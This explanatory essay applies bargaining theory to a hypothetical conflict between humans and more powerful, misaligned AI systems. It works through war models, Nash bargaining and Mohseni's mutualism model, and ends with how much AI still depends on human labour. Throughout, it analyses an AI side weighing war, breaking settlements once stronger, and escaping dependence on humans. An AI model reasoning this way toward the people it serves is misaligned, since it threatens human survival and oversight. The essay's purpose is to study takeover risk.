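# How large a share humans could win in a bargain with more powerful AI systems, and why it would shrink

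## Why a weaker party gets anything in a settlement

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and political science, studies how parties divide something they all want when any of them can refuse a proposed division. Political scientists use it to explain why states settle most of their disputes but sometimes fight. In the last few years, some writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to a possible future in which AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones and are strong enough to defeat humans in an open conflict. They ask why such systems would leave humans anything, and for how long.

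In theory, humans could get a share whether or not the AI systems are kind, because fighting wastes resources that the winner would otherwise own. A side that expects to win can therefore do better by conceding a little than by fighting for everything, and a weaker side can hold out for part of what the fight would have wasted. It is harder to say how long the settlement would last, since the stronger side may later see a chance to take back what it conceded.

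A *settlement* is a division of resources and rights that both sides accept instead of fighting, whether or not anyone writes it down. The *human share*, h, is the fraction of the disputed resources that humans hold under a settlement, from 0 to 1. The *AI side*, the AI systems that bargain with humans, holds the rest.

A settlement doesn't require formal negotiation. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* follows the economist Thomas Schelling in treating any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources as bargaining, including lawsuits, algorithmic trading, and diplomacy between national AI projects. Two sides can even settle without communicating. For example, if the AI side took over one region's power stations and stopped at the border of the next because it expected humans to fight there, that border would be a settlement.

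### Conflict as a costly lottery

The standard model comes from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why wars recur even though they are destructive. Both sides know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting, so both would do better to agree on a division in advance, even if each expects to gain more from war than it loses. An explanation of war between rational parties therefore has to show what kept them from reaching that agreement.

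Fearon treats war as a costly lottery. In his example, two people have to divide $100, and either can force a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

The $30 apiece is the *disagreement point*, what each side would get without an agreement. The *bargaining range* is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to conflict, here any that gives each side between $30 and $70. It is $40 wide because fighting would cost the two sides $20 each. People who dislike risk will accept an even wider range, since a settlement also spares them the gamble.

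### The bargaining range, step by step

A later version of the model is easier to apply to AI because it combines both sides' costs into one number. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell assumes that the winner takes all the disputed resources and that fighting destroys a fraction of them. Let w be the *chance of winning*, the probability that the AI side would win an open conflict. Let d be *destruction*, the fraction of the disputed resources that the conflict would destroy.

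Humans win with probability 1 − w and then own what remains, which is 1 − d. If they lose, they own nothing. Conflict is therefore worth (1 − w)(1 − d) to them, and they should accept any settlement that gives them at least that much:

h ≥ (1 − w)(1 − d)

The AI side wins with probability w, so conflict is worth w(1 − d) to it. Under a settlement it holds 1 − h. It accepts whenever 1 − h is at least w(1 − d), which rearranges to:

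h ≤ 1 − w(1 − d)

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper one gives the width of the range:

1 − w(1 − d) − (1 − w)(1 − d) = 1 − (1 − d) = d

If each side is equally likely to win a fight that would destroy a fifth of everything, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so humans will not accept less than 0.4 and the AI side will not let them have more than 0.6. If the AI side instead has a 95% chance of winning and the fight would destroy only a tenth, fighting is worth 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to humans and 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 to the AI side, so the human share can lie anywhere from 0.045 to 0.145.

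| Chance that the AI side wins (w) | Destruction (d) | Least humans accept | Most the AI side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.145 |

The width of the range depends only on how much a conflict would destroy; the chance of winning doesn't affect it. The chance of winning does determine where the range sits, so a lopsided balance of power moves the range towards zero without eliminating it.

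In the last row humans have a 5% chance of winning, yet nearly all of the range lies above 5%. The likely winner gains more from avoiding a fight because it would probably own whatever the fighting destroyed. The AI side's expected loss from destruction is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, against 0.005 for humans. Even if the AI side were certain to win, humans could still get a share of up to d.

Powell describes the same logic as a choice between buying the other side off and fighting it. An AI side that offers humans 0.045 keeps 0.955, while fighting would get it 0.855, so it gains 0.1, which is d, by making the offer. If the odds were reversed and humans were the 95% favourites, the AI side would have to concede 0.855 to avoid a fight. It would then keep 0.145 instead of the 0.045 it would get by fighting, again a gain of 0.1. A party that knows the odds therefore does better to make the concession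 than to fight, however large the concession is.

A party has reason to reopen the existing division only when it expects to get more from conflict than it already holds. Humans hold nearly everything today, so the AI side could have reason to do so even with poor odds of winning. If it had a 20% chance of winning and conflict would destroy a fifth of the resources, its expected share from conflict would be 16% of the original total. It could credibly threaten conflict if it held less than that.

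The quantity d is a fraction of whatever is in dispute. Fearon similarly measures the losses from war relative to the possible gains, so the same war matters less to a party with more to win. If the AI side's aims extended to resources beyond Earth, a war that ruined much of the planet might destroy only a tiny fraction of what it wanted, and the bargaining range would be no wider than that fraction. Humans would count their dead as well as their lost property, which would lower the least they would accept. That would make peace easier to reach but weaken their bargaining position.

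### Why a bargain that exists can still fail

Since a range always exists under these conditions, the model predicts peace, and wars need a further cause. Fearon finds two mechanisms convincing. The parties may have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it, so they cannot locate the range. Or they may know the range but face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have reason to break it and nothing will hold that side to it.

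Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but prefers living in peace to an open gunfight. Both would be better off if they held back, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise to. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a victim who has been killed cannot use tit-for-tat, the strategy of answering a betrayal with a betrayal next time.

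Mistaken estimates of the odds and commitment problems can each prevent a settlement between humans and a stronger AI side. With a commitment problem, humans could also lose their share after accepting a settlement, because they could not punish a breach that eliminated them.

### From states to AI systems

The application to AI developed partly in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. In April 2024, commenters there discussed a paper by Leonard Dung, which argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, under Chris Leong's post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes on the economics of AI, objected that the argument ignored what social scientists know about war. Citing Fearon, he wrote that war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade, largely regardless of whether the parties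 share values. He added that economists routinely model people as indifferent to strangers' interests without predicting constant violence. Barnett thought a compromise was more or less the default outcome, and that humans might receive less than 1% of world income and still enjoy a high absolute standard of living.

Barnett also claimed that the models are robust to differences in power. The algebra supports this only for the existence of a bargaining range, because w does not affect the range's width. The human share still falls as w rises.

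Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, answered that "economists are still pretty confused about war" and that nobody should defer to the simplest model when there is no consensus on why actual wars happen. In Wei Dai's example, the AI side puts its chance of winning at 99%, while humans put theirs at 50%. If conflict would destroy a tenth of the prize (d = 0.1), the AI side would demand at least 0.891 of the prize and humans at least 0.45, for a total of 1.34 times what is available. Both sides could be satisfied only if conflict would destroy at least about a third of the prize.

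Barnett granted that human irrationality could cause such a war, with a probability of perhaps more than 10%, but denied that it was the default, since humans are already irrational and most of them are not at war. Wei Dai replied that people have centuries of evidence about wars with one another and none about wars with AI systems, so their beliefs about the latter could be wildly wrong.

Wei Dai thought a different cause more likely. Peace needs a means of enforcement that both sides trust and that uses up less than the war would. Humans would need assurance that the AI side would not take everything they owned once it was stronger. In the model, the whole gain from peace is d, so inspections and guarantees that used up more than d would make peace worse than war. Wei Dai expected that humans who agreed to peace without credible assurances would lose their holdings fairly soon, either gradually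 through fraud and pressure or all at once. Barnett's argument addressed why a settlement would be worth making, while Wei Dai's objection concerned what would keep it in force.

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, credited a comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai as a partial inspiration for a full treatment, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which the journal *AI and Society* published online in July 2025. Goldstein takes over the bargaining model and reaches a gloomier conclusion than Barnett, finding a significant chance of war even if both sides play their best strategies. (Readers who consult the paper should know that it misstates one end of the range. It places the possible bargains between one side's value for war and the other's, which in an even fight that destroys 20% would leave a single point at 0.4. The upper end has to be one minus the other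 side's value for war, or 0.6.)

Besides disagreement about the odds and shifts in power that would make AI promises hard to believe, Goldstein warns that humans and AI systems may lack shared limits on war. Human armies limit their wars by stopping at conspicuous lines that each expects the other to respect, such as a coast, a border, or the distinctions between soldiers and civilians and between nuclear and conventional weapons. Schelling called these lines focal points. They work best when they mean the same thing to both sides, but AI systems may have no civilians or cities to be spared in exchange for human ones, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, yet each chooses total war if it expects the other to. In the bargaining model, expecting a more destructive war widens the range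 of settlements both sides would accept, so both have more reason to settle beforehand and more to lose if they fail.

### What the model takes for granted

The algebra treats each side as a single decision-maker. Fearon says his subject is the "rational unitary actor" and sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Humans who expected to do well under AI rule might accept terms that most other people would refuse. Goldstein argues that the AI side would not need a government. It could be one very capable system, a swarm of identical copies, or a corporation of different systems, and even poorly coordinated systems could wage a guerrilla war inside a state. But coordination would affect their chances of winning. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot act together.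 A divided AI side would be easier to resist but harder to settle with, because no system could accept terms on behalf of the rest. Barnett doubted that a war would have all humans on one side and all AI systems on the other.

The model also assumes that the parties can divide the prize in any proportion. Land, energy and computing hardware can be divided almost this freely, but a throne cannot. A dispute over which prince should have Spain's led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that many disputes are inherently indivisible, since parties can even out a deal with money or other concessions, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, or use a lottery, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell goes further, arguing that some agreement better than war exists even when the prize is indivisible, and that the real obstacle is getting the parties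 to abide by it, since the loser of a coin toss for a throne would still have an army to fight with.

The assumption that both sides know the odds of winning is the shakiest one when one party is an AI system. Even states with long experience of each other misjudge those odds. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over one. Japan could not easily correct the Russian view, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped them prevent it.

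Goldstein expects both sides to misjudge their odds more badly when one side is an AI system. A benchmark score cannot be converted into a probability of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions. Some humans may also refuse to believe that an AI system could be an opponent, which amounts to setting their own chance of winning at 1. These are reasons to expect large errors, but they do not show whether the two sides would err in opposite directions. If both overrated the AI side equally, they could still settle, on terms worse for humans than the true odds warranted.

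Attitudes to risk also matter. Fearon assumes that neither side prefers a fifty-fifty gamble on everything to a certain half. He supports this by noting that state leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have, but this is evidence about people. An AI system whose goal required total control might see little value in a half share, and then no concession that humans could bear to make would persuade it to settle.

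### Which AI systems the argument covers

Goldstein restricts the paper to AI systems with three features. Their goals conflict with human goals. They reason strategically, anticipating what others will decide and planning around it. They also have roughly human-level power, enough for cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and Goldstein excludes much stronger ones, writing that "such models have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the losses from conflict shrink towards nothing as the gap in power widens.

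In the notation above, w approaches 1 and d approaches 0 together. At w = 0.999 and d = 0.001, there is still a range, from about 0.001 to 0.002, but a small error or a passing inconvenience would outweigh everything the AI side could save by bargaining.

The comparison with ants depends on an assumption Goldstein does not argue for, that an overwhelmingly stronger side would also lose little by winning. An AI side could be certain to win against humans who could still destroy a tenth of its power supply before they lost, and the two sides could then bargain over that tenth. Whether far stronger systems would have reason to settle therefore depends on what humans could still destroy or withhold.

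Goldstein calls the span between too weak and too strong a wide middle, but leaves open how long AI systems would stay in it. This matters because a settlement outlasts the conditions that produced it. Suppose humans accepted a share of 0.4 when the odds were even, leaving the AI side with 0.6. If the AI side later became a 95% favourite in a conflict that would destroy a tenth of the resources, fighting would be worth 0.855 to it. That is more than its 0.6 share, so it would have reason to demand new terms.

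## How large a share the models give humans

If the AI side were certain to win a conflict (w = 1), the bargaining range would run from 0 to d, the share of the disputed resources that removing humans would use up. If d were 2%, humans could get no more than 2%, whether they need 1% or 30% to live on.

Comparing each side's best alternative to an agreement leads to the same ceiling. If the AI side is certain to win, the humans' alternative is extinction, and almost any terms are better than that. The AI side's alternative is to remove the humans and take what they held. Its losses would include the effort of overcoming resistance and whatever humans destroyed on purpose before they lost. A self-interested AI side would give up as much as those losses to avoid a conflict, but no more. Human suffering does not raise the ceiling, because such an AI side counts only its own losses.

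*Agenda*, an essay on trade with partly misaligned AI systems, imagines a system that could almost certainly take over but offers humans 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid a small risk of losing. In the war model, an AI side with a 99.9% chance of winning a fight that destroyed nothing would expect to hold 99.9% whether it fought or made the deal, so it would prefer the deal only if it disliked risk or expected some destruction. The essay concedes that a fair deal on such terms would mean alignment had already failed catastrophically, although 0.1% of the reachable universe is far more than humans hold today.

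### What picks a point inside the range

The range gives only upper and lower limits on the human share, and these can be far apart. In the example where the AI side has a 95% chance of winning, the upper limit is 0.145, more than three times the lower limit of 0.045.

The human share depends partly on who makes the final offer. Fearon's model allows only a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) note. If the AI side makes it, it can offer humans slightly more than 0.045, and they do no better by refusing. If humans make it, they can ask for almost 0.145. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) leaves such models aside because, in them, whoever makes the offers has all the bargaining power. In most negotiations, the other side can make a counteroffer.

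Rubinstein had analysed that case in 1982. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide a prize, with no limit on the number of rounds, and delay makes the prize worth less to both. The discount factor, β, measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one, so a patient party has a β near 1. Each proposer offers the other side exactly what waiting for its own turn would be worth. Let a be the share the AI side demands when it proposes, b the share humans demand when they propose, and βA and βH the two discount factors. Then:

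1 − a = βH × b

1 − b = βA × a

Solving the two equations gives the AI side's share when it proposes first:

a = (1 − βH) / (1 − βA × βH)

If both sides have a discount factor of 0.99, the AI side gets 0.503 of the prize, almost an even split. If humans are slightly less patient, with a discount factor of 0.97, the AI side gets 0.756, a shift of about a quarter of the prize.

In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) illustrates the effect of impatience with a seller who values a house at £50,000 and a buyer who values it at £70,000. If they were equally impatient, they would probably settle at £60,000, but a buyer in desperate need of a home might pay £69,000. It is unclear whether humans or AI systems would be more patient. An AI system that expected its developers to replace it soon would be in a hurry, but one that could wait for its odds to improve would not.

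In this game neither side can fight. Powell (1996) added the option of forcing a settlement. With that option, the outcome depends on whether conflict is something a side chooses or something that might break out by accident.

If war happens only when one side chooses it, Muthoo explains, a fallback matters only if it beats what the party would get by continuing to bargain, and the other party need only match it. An employee on £65,001 a year cannot get a raise by threatening to leave for a job that pays £65,000. Two equally patient sides would otherwise split the resources about evenly, but in the 95% example fighting is worth 0.855 to the AI side, so humans have to offer it that much and keep 0.145, the top of the range. If talks might instead collapse into war by accident, delay is risky for both sides. Two sides with the same attitude to risk would then split the saving from peace evenly.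 Humans would get the 0.045 that war is worth to them plus 0.05, their half of the saving, for a total of 0.095.

The result for chosen conflict depends on when a party can walk out. Binmore and colleagues report that it holds when a party can walk out only after refusing the other side's offer. If a party can also walk out as soon as the other side refuses its own offer, it can present that offer as final. The game then has several equilibria (stable combinations of strategies), and in some of them the other side believes the threat to walk out.

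Humans hold nearly everything while talks continue, so they lose little by delaying and can hold out for a larger share, much as a seller who enjoys living in the house can hold out for a better price. Muthoo adds that this advantage disappears once the other side's fallback is attractive enough to decide the outcome. Fear of a breakdown in the talks weakens whichever side dislikes risk more, and that would probably be humans if they thought their survival was at stake.

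A party can also gain by making it hard for itself to back down. Muthoo gives Schelling's example of union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders couldn't accept a low offer even if they wanted to. The more a party would lose by backing down, the more likely the other side is to give way, but if both sides commit to incompatible demands and would lose too much by retreating, the talks fail. Binmore and colleagues, like Schelling, doubt that real bargainers can often bind themselves to take-it-or-leave-it positions, but they think such commitments would be overwhelmingly important where possible.

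Economists often compress all of this into one number. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational parties would choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Nash derived this rule, now known as the Nash solution, from a few axioms, one of which treats the parties symmetrically. According to Anbarci and Sun, Harsanyi and Selten introduced a version for unequal parties in 1972, and Kalai later derived it more simply from three of Nash's axioms. In that version each side's gain carries an exponent for its bargaining power. If the AI side's power is p, between 0 and 1, and humans have the remaining 1 − p, the agreement maximises:

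(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI side's gain)^p

When both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, humans get their disagreement value plus a fraction 1 − p of whatever peace saves. In the war model that means:

h = (1 − w)(1 − d) + (1 − p)d

If the AI side has a 95% chance of winning a conflict (w = 0.95) and the conflict would destroy 10% of what is at stake (d = 0.1), humans get 9.5% of the total when bargaining power is equal (p = 0.5) and 5.5% when p is 0.9. If the AI side is certain to win, humans get (1 − p)d, a fraction of what removing them would destroy.

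The formula has a basis in haggling, where two sides take turns making offers. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree in any one round becomes negligible, provided the modeller chooses the right disagreement point. The more patient side has more bargaining power if the pressure comes from impatience, but the two sides' bargaining powers approach equality if it comes from the risk that talks will break down.

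### Adding what humans supply

In the war model, an AI side that wins makes full use of whatever survives. If it still needed people to run power stations or build chips, it would also lose their work by winning. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, builds that dependence into a bargaining model. (In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners.) Earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI systems mostly compared peace with war. Mohseni compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI and asks when humans would be at least as well off as they were then.

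The model has one unit of resources, of which humans hold h and the AI side holds 1 − h. Human wellbeing rises with h. In Mohseni's computations it equals 1 − e^(−sh), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands, so equal increases in h add less and less wellbeing. Before AI, humans held everything and s was 1, so their wellbeing was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can reach the same wellbeing with a smaller share. The *needed share*, n, is the share at which they reach it. With this formula n equals 1/s, so if AI made resources five times as productive in human hands, n would be 0.2.

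The AI side pursues its own goal, and its capability, κ, is its output per unit of resources. It reaches that rate only if humans hold at least an upkeep share, m, which sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. If humans hold less than m, the AI side works without effective human help and produces only a fraction θ as much. This fraction, its *independence*, ranges from 0, where it can produce nothing without humans, to 1, where it does not need them.

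| Human share | AI side's output |
|---|---|
| At least m | κ(1 − h) |
| Less than m | θκ(1 − h) |

If bargaining fails, the AI side has all the resources but no human help, so it produces θκ. Humans may also be able to damage the AI side. The *imposable cost*, γ, is that damage as a fraction of κ, the most the AI side could produce. The AI side's disagreement point is therefore κ(θ − γ).

Now suppose the AI side gives no weight to human wellbeing (α = 0). It prefers a settlement in which humans hold at least m to no agreement only if:

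κ(1 − h) > κ(θ − γ)

Dividing both sides by κ and rearranging gives a limit on the human share:

h < 1 − θ + γ

The limit is the sum of two kinds of leverage. The AI side would lose 1 − θ of its potential output without human cooperation, and humans could destroy a further γ. When the AI side is fully independent (θ = 1), only γ remains, so the limit equals the removal-cost ceiling.

Mohseni's theorem assumes that γ is no larger than θ, so humans cannot destroy more than the AI side would produce alone. Under that assumption, the AI side will accept a share that lifts humans above their pre-AI position only if n < 1 − θ + γ. This condition is not sufficient on its own, but such a share does exist if m is also below 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 1, the upkeep share has no effect on output, and the AI side will accept such a share if and only if n < γ.

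The upkeep share matters because people who cannot keep their infrastructure running cannot offer cooperation. Suppose θ = 0.7, γ = 0.05 and n = 0.2, but upkeep takes 0.4. The limit is 0.35, which is less than upkeep takes, so the AI side will not cover it. Without human help, the AI side will concede at most γ/θ, about 0.07, to avoid the damage humans could do. Humans therefore cannot get the 0.2 they need, even though 0.2 is below the limit.

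### Working the limit with numbers

If θ stays at 0.7 and γ at 0.05, the AI side could produce 70% of its potential output alone, and humans could destroy 5%. The limit on the human share is then 1 − 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.35, well above the 0.2 that humans need when upkeep requires few resources. If humans hold 0.2, the AI side produces 0.8κ, compared with 0.65κ if talks fail, so it has reason to agree.

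If independence rises to 0.9 and the imposable cost falls to 0.02, the limit is 0.12. The AI side could then get 0.88κ without an agreement, more than the 0.8κ it would keep after conceding 0.2, so it would not accept any settlement that restores the human position. Even at the limit, human wellbeing would be about 71% of its pre-AI level, by Mohseni's formula with s = 5.

| Independence (θ) | Imposable cost (γ) | Limit on the human share | Can humans get more than 0.2? |
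|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Yes, if upkeep takes less than 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.12 | No |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

The last row shows that an AI side with no use for humans might still leave them enough if humans could destroy a quarter of what it could produce. But only that threat would keep the peace, and the AI side would do better if humans did not exist. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, which requires both sides to gain. Both gain only if n and m are below 1 − θ, whatever the value of γ. In the first row, any human share between 0.30 and 0.35 depends on what humans could destroy.

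These limits assume that the AI side's output is proportional to the resources it holds. If its returns diminished, giving up a fifth of the resources would reduce its output by less than a fifth. In the second case, with θ = 0.9 and γ = 0.02, if output grew with the square root of the AI side's share, it would accept any human share h for which √(1 − h) is more than 0.88, which puts the limit at about 0.226. Humans could then get the 0.2 they need, even though the AI side would not depend on them or care about them any more than before. How strongly the AI side's returns diminish therefore matters as much as θ and γ, and the theorem's assumption of proportional output is the least favourable to humans unless returns increase with scale.

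### Why capability cancels out of one kind of leverage

An AI side could become a thousand times more capable without changing the limit, as long as θ and γ stayed the same. Capability multiplies both what the AI side produces with human help and what it produces alone by the same factor. If humans account for 30% of its potential output, they still account for 30% after κ doubles, and the AI side would still give up as much as 30% of the resources to keep them working. If the AI side does not care about humans, the limit depends on how much of the work still needs them.

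The imposable cost behaves differently because it is a fraction of κ. If humans could destroy 5 units of output, γ would be 0.05 when the AI side can produce 100 units and 0.005 when it can produce 1,000. Humans would keep this leverage only if the damage they could do grew as fast as the AI side's productive capacity. That could happen without any effort on their part if their means of harm scaled with the AI side's economy. For example, people who could shut down a tenth of all data centres would keep γ near a tenth however much those data centres produced. The theorem does not determine how large θ and γ might be in practice, which is an empirical question.

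Capability can also act indirectly. More capable systems may need less human help, which would raise θ. Mohseni presents this as an assumption, not a result. Better technology could also raise s and so lower n. A smaller share would then be enough, and exchange could keep humans whole at higher levels of independence.

### What humans get when the AI side bargains well

The limit is the most the AI side would concede, and it may concede much less. Mohseni represents the AI side's advantages in patience, commitment and speed with the bargaining power p in the Nash solution. The imposable cost is zero for the rest of the analysis, so the limit is 1 − θ.

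As p approaches 1, an uncaring AI side pushes humans down to either their disagreement point or the bare upkeep that keeps them working, whichever is better for them. This assumes that the AI side would rather provide that upkeep than produce alone. Both outcomes can be worse than life before AI. If bargaining failed, humans might lose land, energy and materials, either in a war or because the AI side outbid them, and bargaining protects them only from ending up worse off than that. Both sides could therefore accept a peaceful settlement that leaves humans worse off than if they had never met the AI side.

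Suppose s = 3, so that humans need a third of the resources, and upkeep takes 0.05. If humans would lose half of their pre-AI wellbeing when bargaining failed, an AI side with nearly all the bargaining power would leave them about 0.127 of the resources, just enough to match that half. If they would lose 95%, upkeep alone would leave them better off than failure, so they would hold 0.05 and have about 22% of their former wellbeing. Both results hold even at θ = 0, where the AI side could produce nothing without humans, so total dependence on humans does not guarantee them a large share.

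The human share also never rises as θ increases. Greater independence leaves the AI side with more if there is no agreement, so it gains less from agreeing, and any given concession removes a larger fraction of that gain. At θ = 0.3, raising the human share from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the AI side's gain from 0.5 to 0.4, a loss of a fifth. At θ = 0.6, the same concession cuts it from 0.2 to 0.1, a loss of half. The Nash solution depends on proportional losses, so a higher θ moves it towards a smaller human share.

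The table shows the size of the effect, calculated from the Nash formula with s = 3, upkeep of 0.05 and a 50% loss from failed bargaining. It uses Mohseni's values for AI bargaining power, 0.15 for weak and 0.85 for strong.

| Independence (θ) | Limit (1 − θ) | Human share, weak AI bargaining power | Human share, strong AI bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
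| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Humans need a share of 0.333 in this case. They still get it at θ = 0.6 against a weak bargainer, but they fall short against a strong one even at θ = 0.3, where the AI side could have conceded 0.70.

Mohseni proves that the human share also moves in only one direction as bargaining power changes, and as the amount humans would lose if talks failed changes. The proof applies when an agreement exists, holds the other parameters fixed, and breaks ties in favour of humans. The share never rises, but it can stay flat for stretches, for example while the AI side pays exactly the cost of upkeep.

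Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. In 62.3% of them, some share would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but the share agreed under the Nash solution did so in only 36.8%. The AI side's bargaining power accounts for the gap. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, produces similar results. On a smaller sample with equal bargaining power, it left both sides better off in 39% of cases, compared with 36% for the Nash solution. A rule that equalises absolute gains reached 59%, but its result depends on the arbitrary units used to measure each side's payoff.

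Mohseni also models a case in which the AI side's capability, independence and bargaining power grow together, along with the amount humans would lose if talks failed. Humans fall below their pre-AI position when θ reaches about 0.34. At that point the AI side still needs them for about two-thirds of its potential output, and it would accept giving them a share large enough to restore their pre-AI position until θ reached 0.67.

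### What competition changes

Rivalry between AI systems could offset their bargaining power. Suppose two or more of them want humans as a partner, and humans can work with only one. The winner produces κ per unit of resources, while a loser produces θκ. Each can afford to raise its bid until winning is worth no more than losing:

κ(1 − h) = θκ

This gives h = 1 − θ, as long as that share covers upkeep. Humans then collect the whole value of their cooperation, and the winning bidder gains nothing from it. At θ = 0.6, competition would raise the human share from 0.17, which a strong single bargainer would concede, to 0.40, more than the third that humans need in that example. At θ = 0.9, it would raise the share only to 0.10, because bidding can't increase the value of human cooperation.

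The bidders also have to be real rivals. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might bargain as a single party. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues found that even with one seller and two buyers, the outcome depends heavily on how and when the parties can communicate. Humans might do better if they could hear all the bids at once than if they had to negotiate with one AI system at a time.

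Competition among humans reduces their share. If several identical groups can supply what the AI side needs, any group that asks for more than its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without a deal, can be replaced by one that accepts less. Mohseni shows that the supplier therefore ends up with only its disagreement payoff, however much the AI side depends on the input. The groups could avoid this only if they sold jointly or if one of them controlled something the others could not provide.

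This also limits what comparative advantage can do for humans. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the supply of AI would be limited, leaving some work to people. Mohseni replies that this shows only that humans add something, so θ is below 1. Exchange alone would leave them as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need and they can charge for it.

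## What humans could withhold or destroy

The limit on the human share is the AI side's dependence on humans (1 − θ) plus the damage humans could do (γ). Estimating both requires knowing what AI systems run on, who keeps it working, and how much of it humans could disable.

### What AI systems still need people for

AI systems still depend on humans almost completely. *A TAI which kills all humans might*, from AI Impacts, argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants that feed the grid. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. With hardware like today's, such systems would need robots to maintain the power supply and the data centres, mine high-purity quartz, turn it into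 silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings to house them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated that question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agreed, though neither had a count. Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain of production, work out how many people it could lose without affecting the AI systems, and track that number over time.

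Some of the work, such as chip making, is specialised. Chip factories cannot operate at scale without a steady supply of workers with the right skills and experience, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC, which Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes as the largest maker of advanced logic chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* gives estimates that the American industry could need nearly 189,000 more workers by the end of the decade and that as many as 157,000 posts could go unfilled.

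Some of what these workers know is hard to write down. Lee imagines everyone in the chip industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI systems on that knowledge, and that capable enough systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

A factory's headcount overstates its dependence on workers, because the factory could run without some of them for a while. During the pandemic, only equipment engineers had to be on site at TSMC's plants, according to an executive cited in Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help*. The company already uses AI to manage the 2,000 to 5,000 machines in each plant. Labour shortages strengthen workers' position for now, but they also push employers to automate. TweakTown's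 *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total* reports that TSMC has responded to shortages by raising pay and using more robotics and AI.

The AI side's loss would also depend on how long humans withheld their help. A data centre without backup power stops as soon as its electricity is cut, but installed chips would keep working for years after the last chip factory closed. A strike by chip makers would therefore barely reduce the AI side's existing output at first, but it would slow growth. That matters more when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, when *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described demand running ahead of supply. For chip making, θ might be close to 1 over a month but would be close to 0 over a decade.

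### How dependence could end

In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes a scale that corresponds closely to θ. If people vanished from farming, output would fall to zero however much machinery they left behind, so θ in farming is 0. It rises above 0 at what Cotra calls *adequacy*, the point at which machines could first produce anything on their own. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow a sector more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left.

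Heavy use of machines does not imply a high θ. Farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without their machines, but the machines alone would harvest nothing. Likewise, AI coding tools could be very valuable to an AI company, but the company would still stall without its staff.

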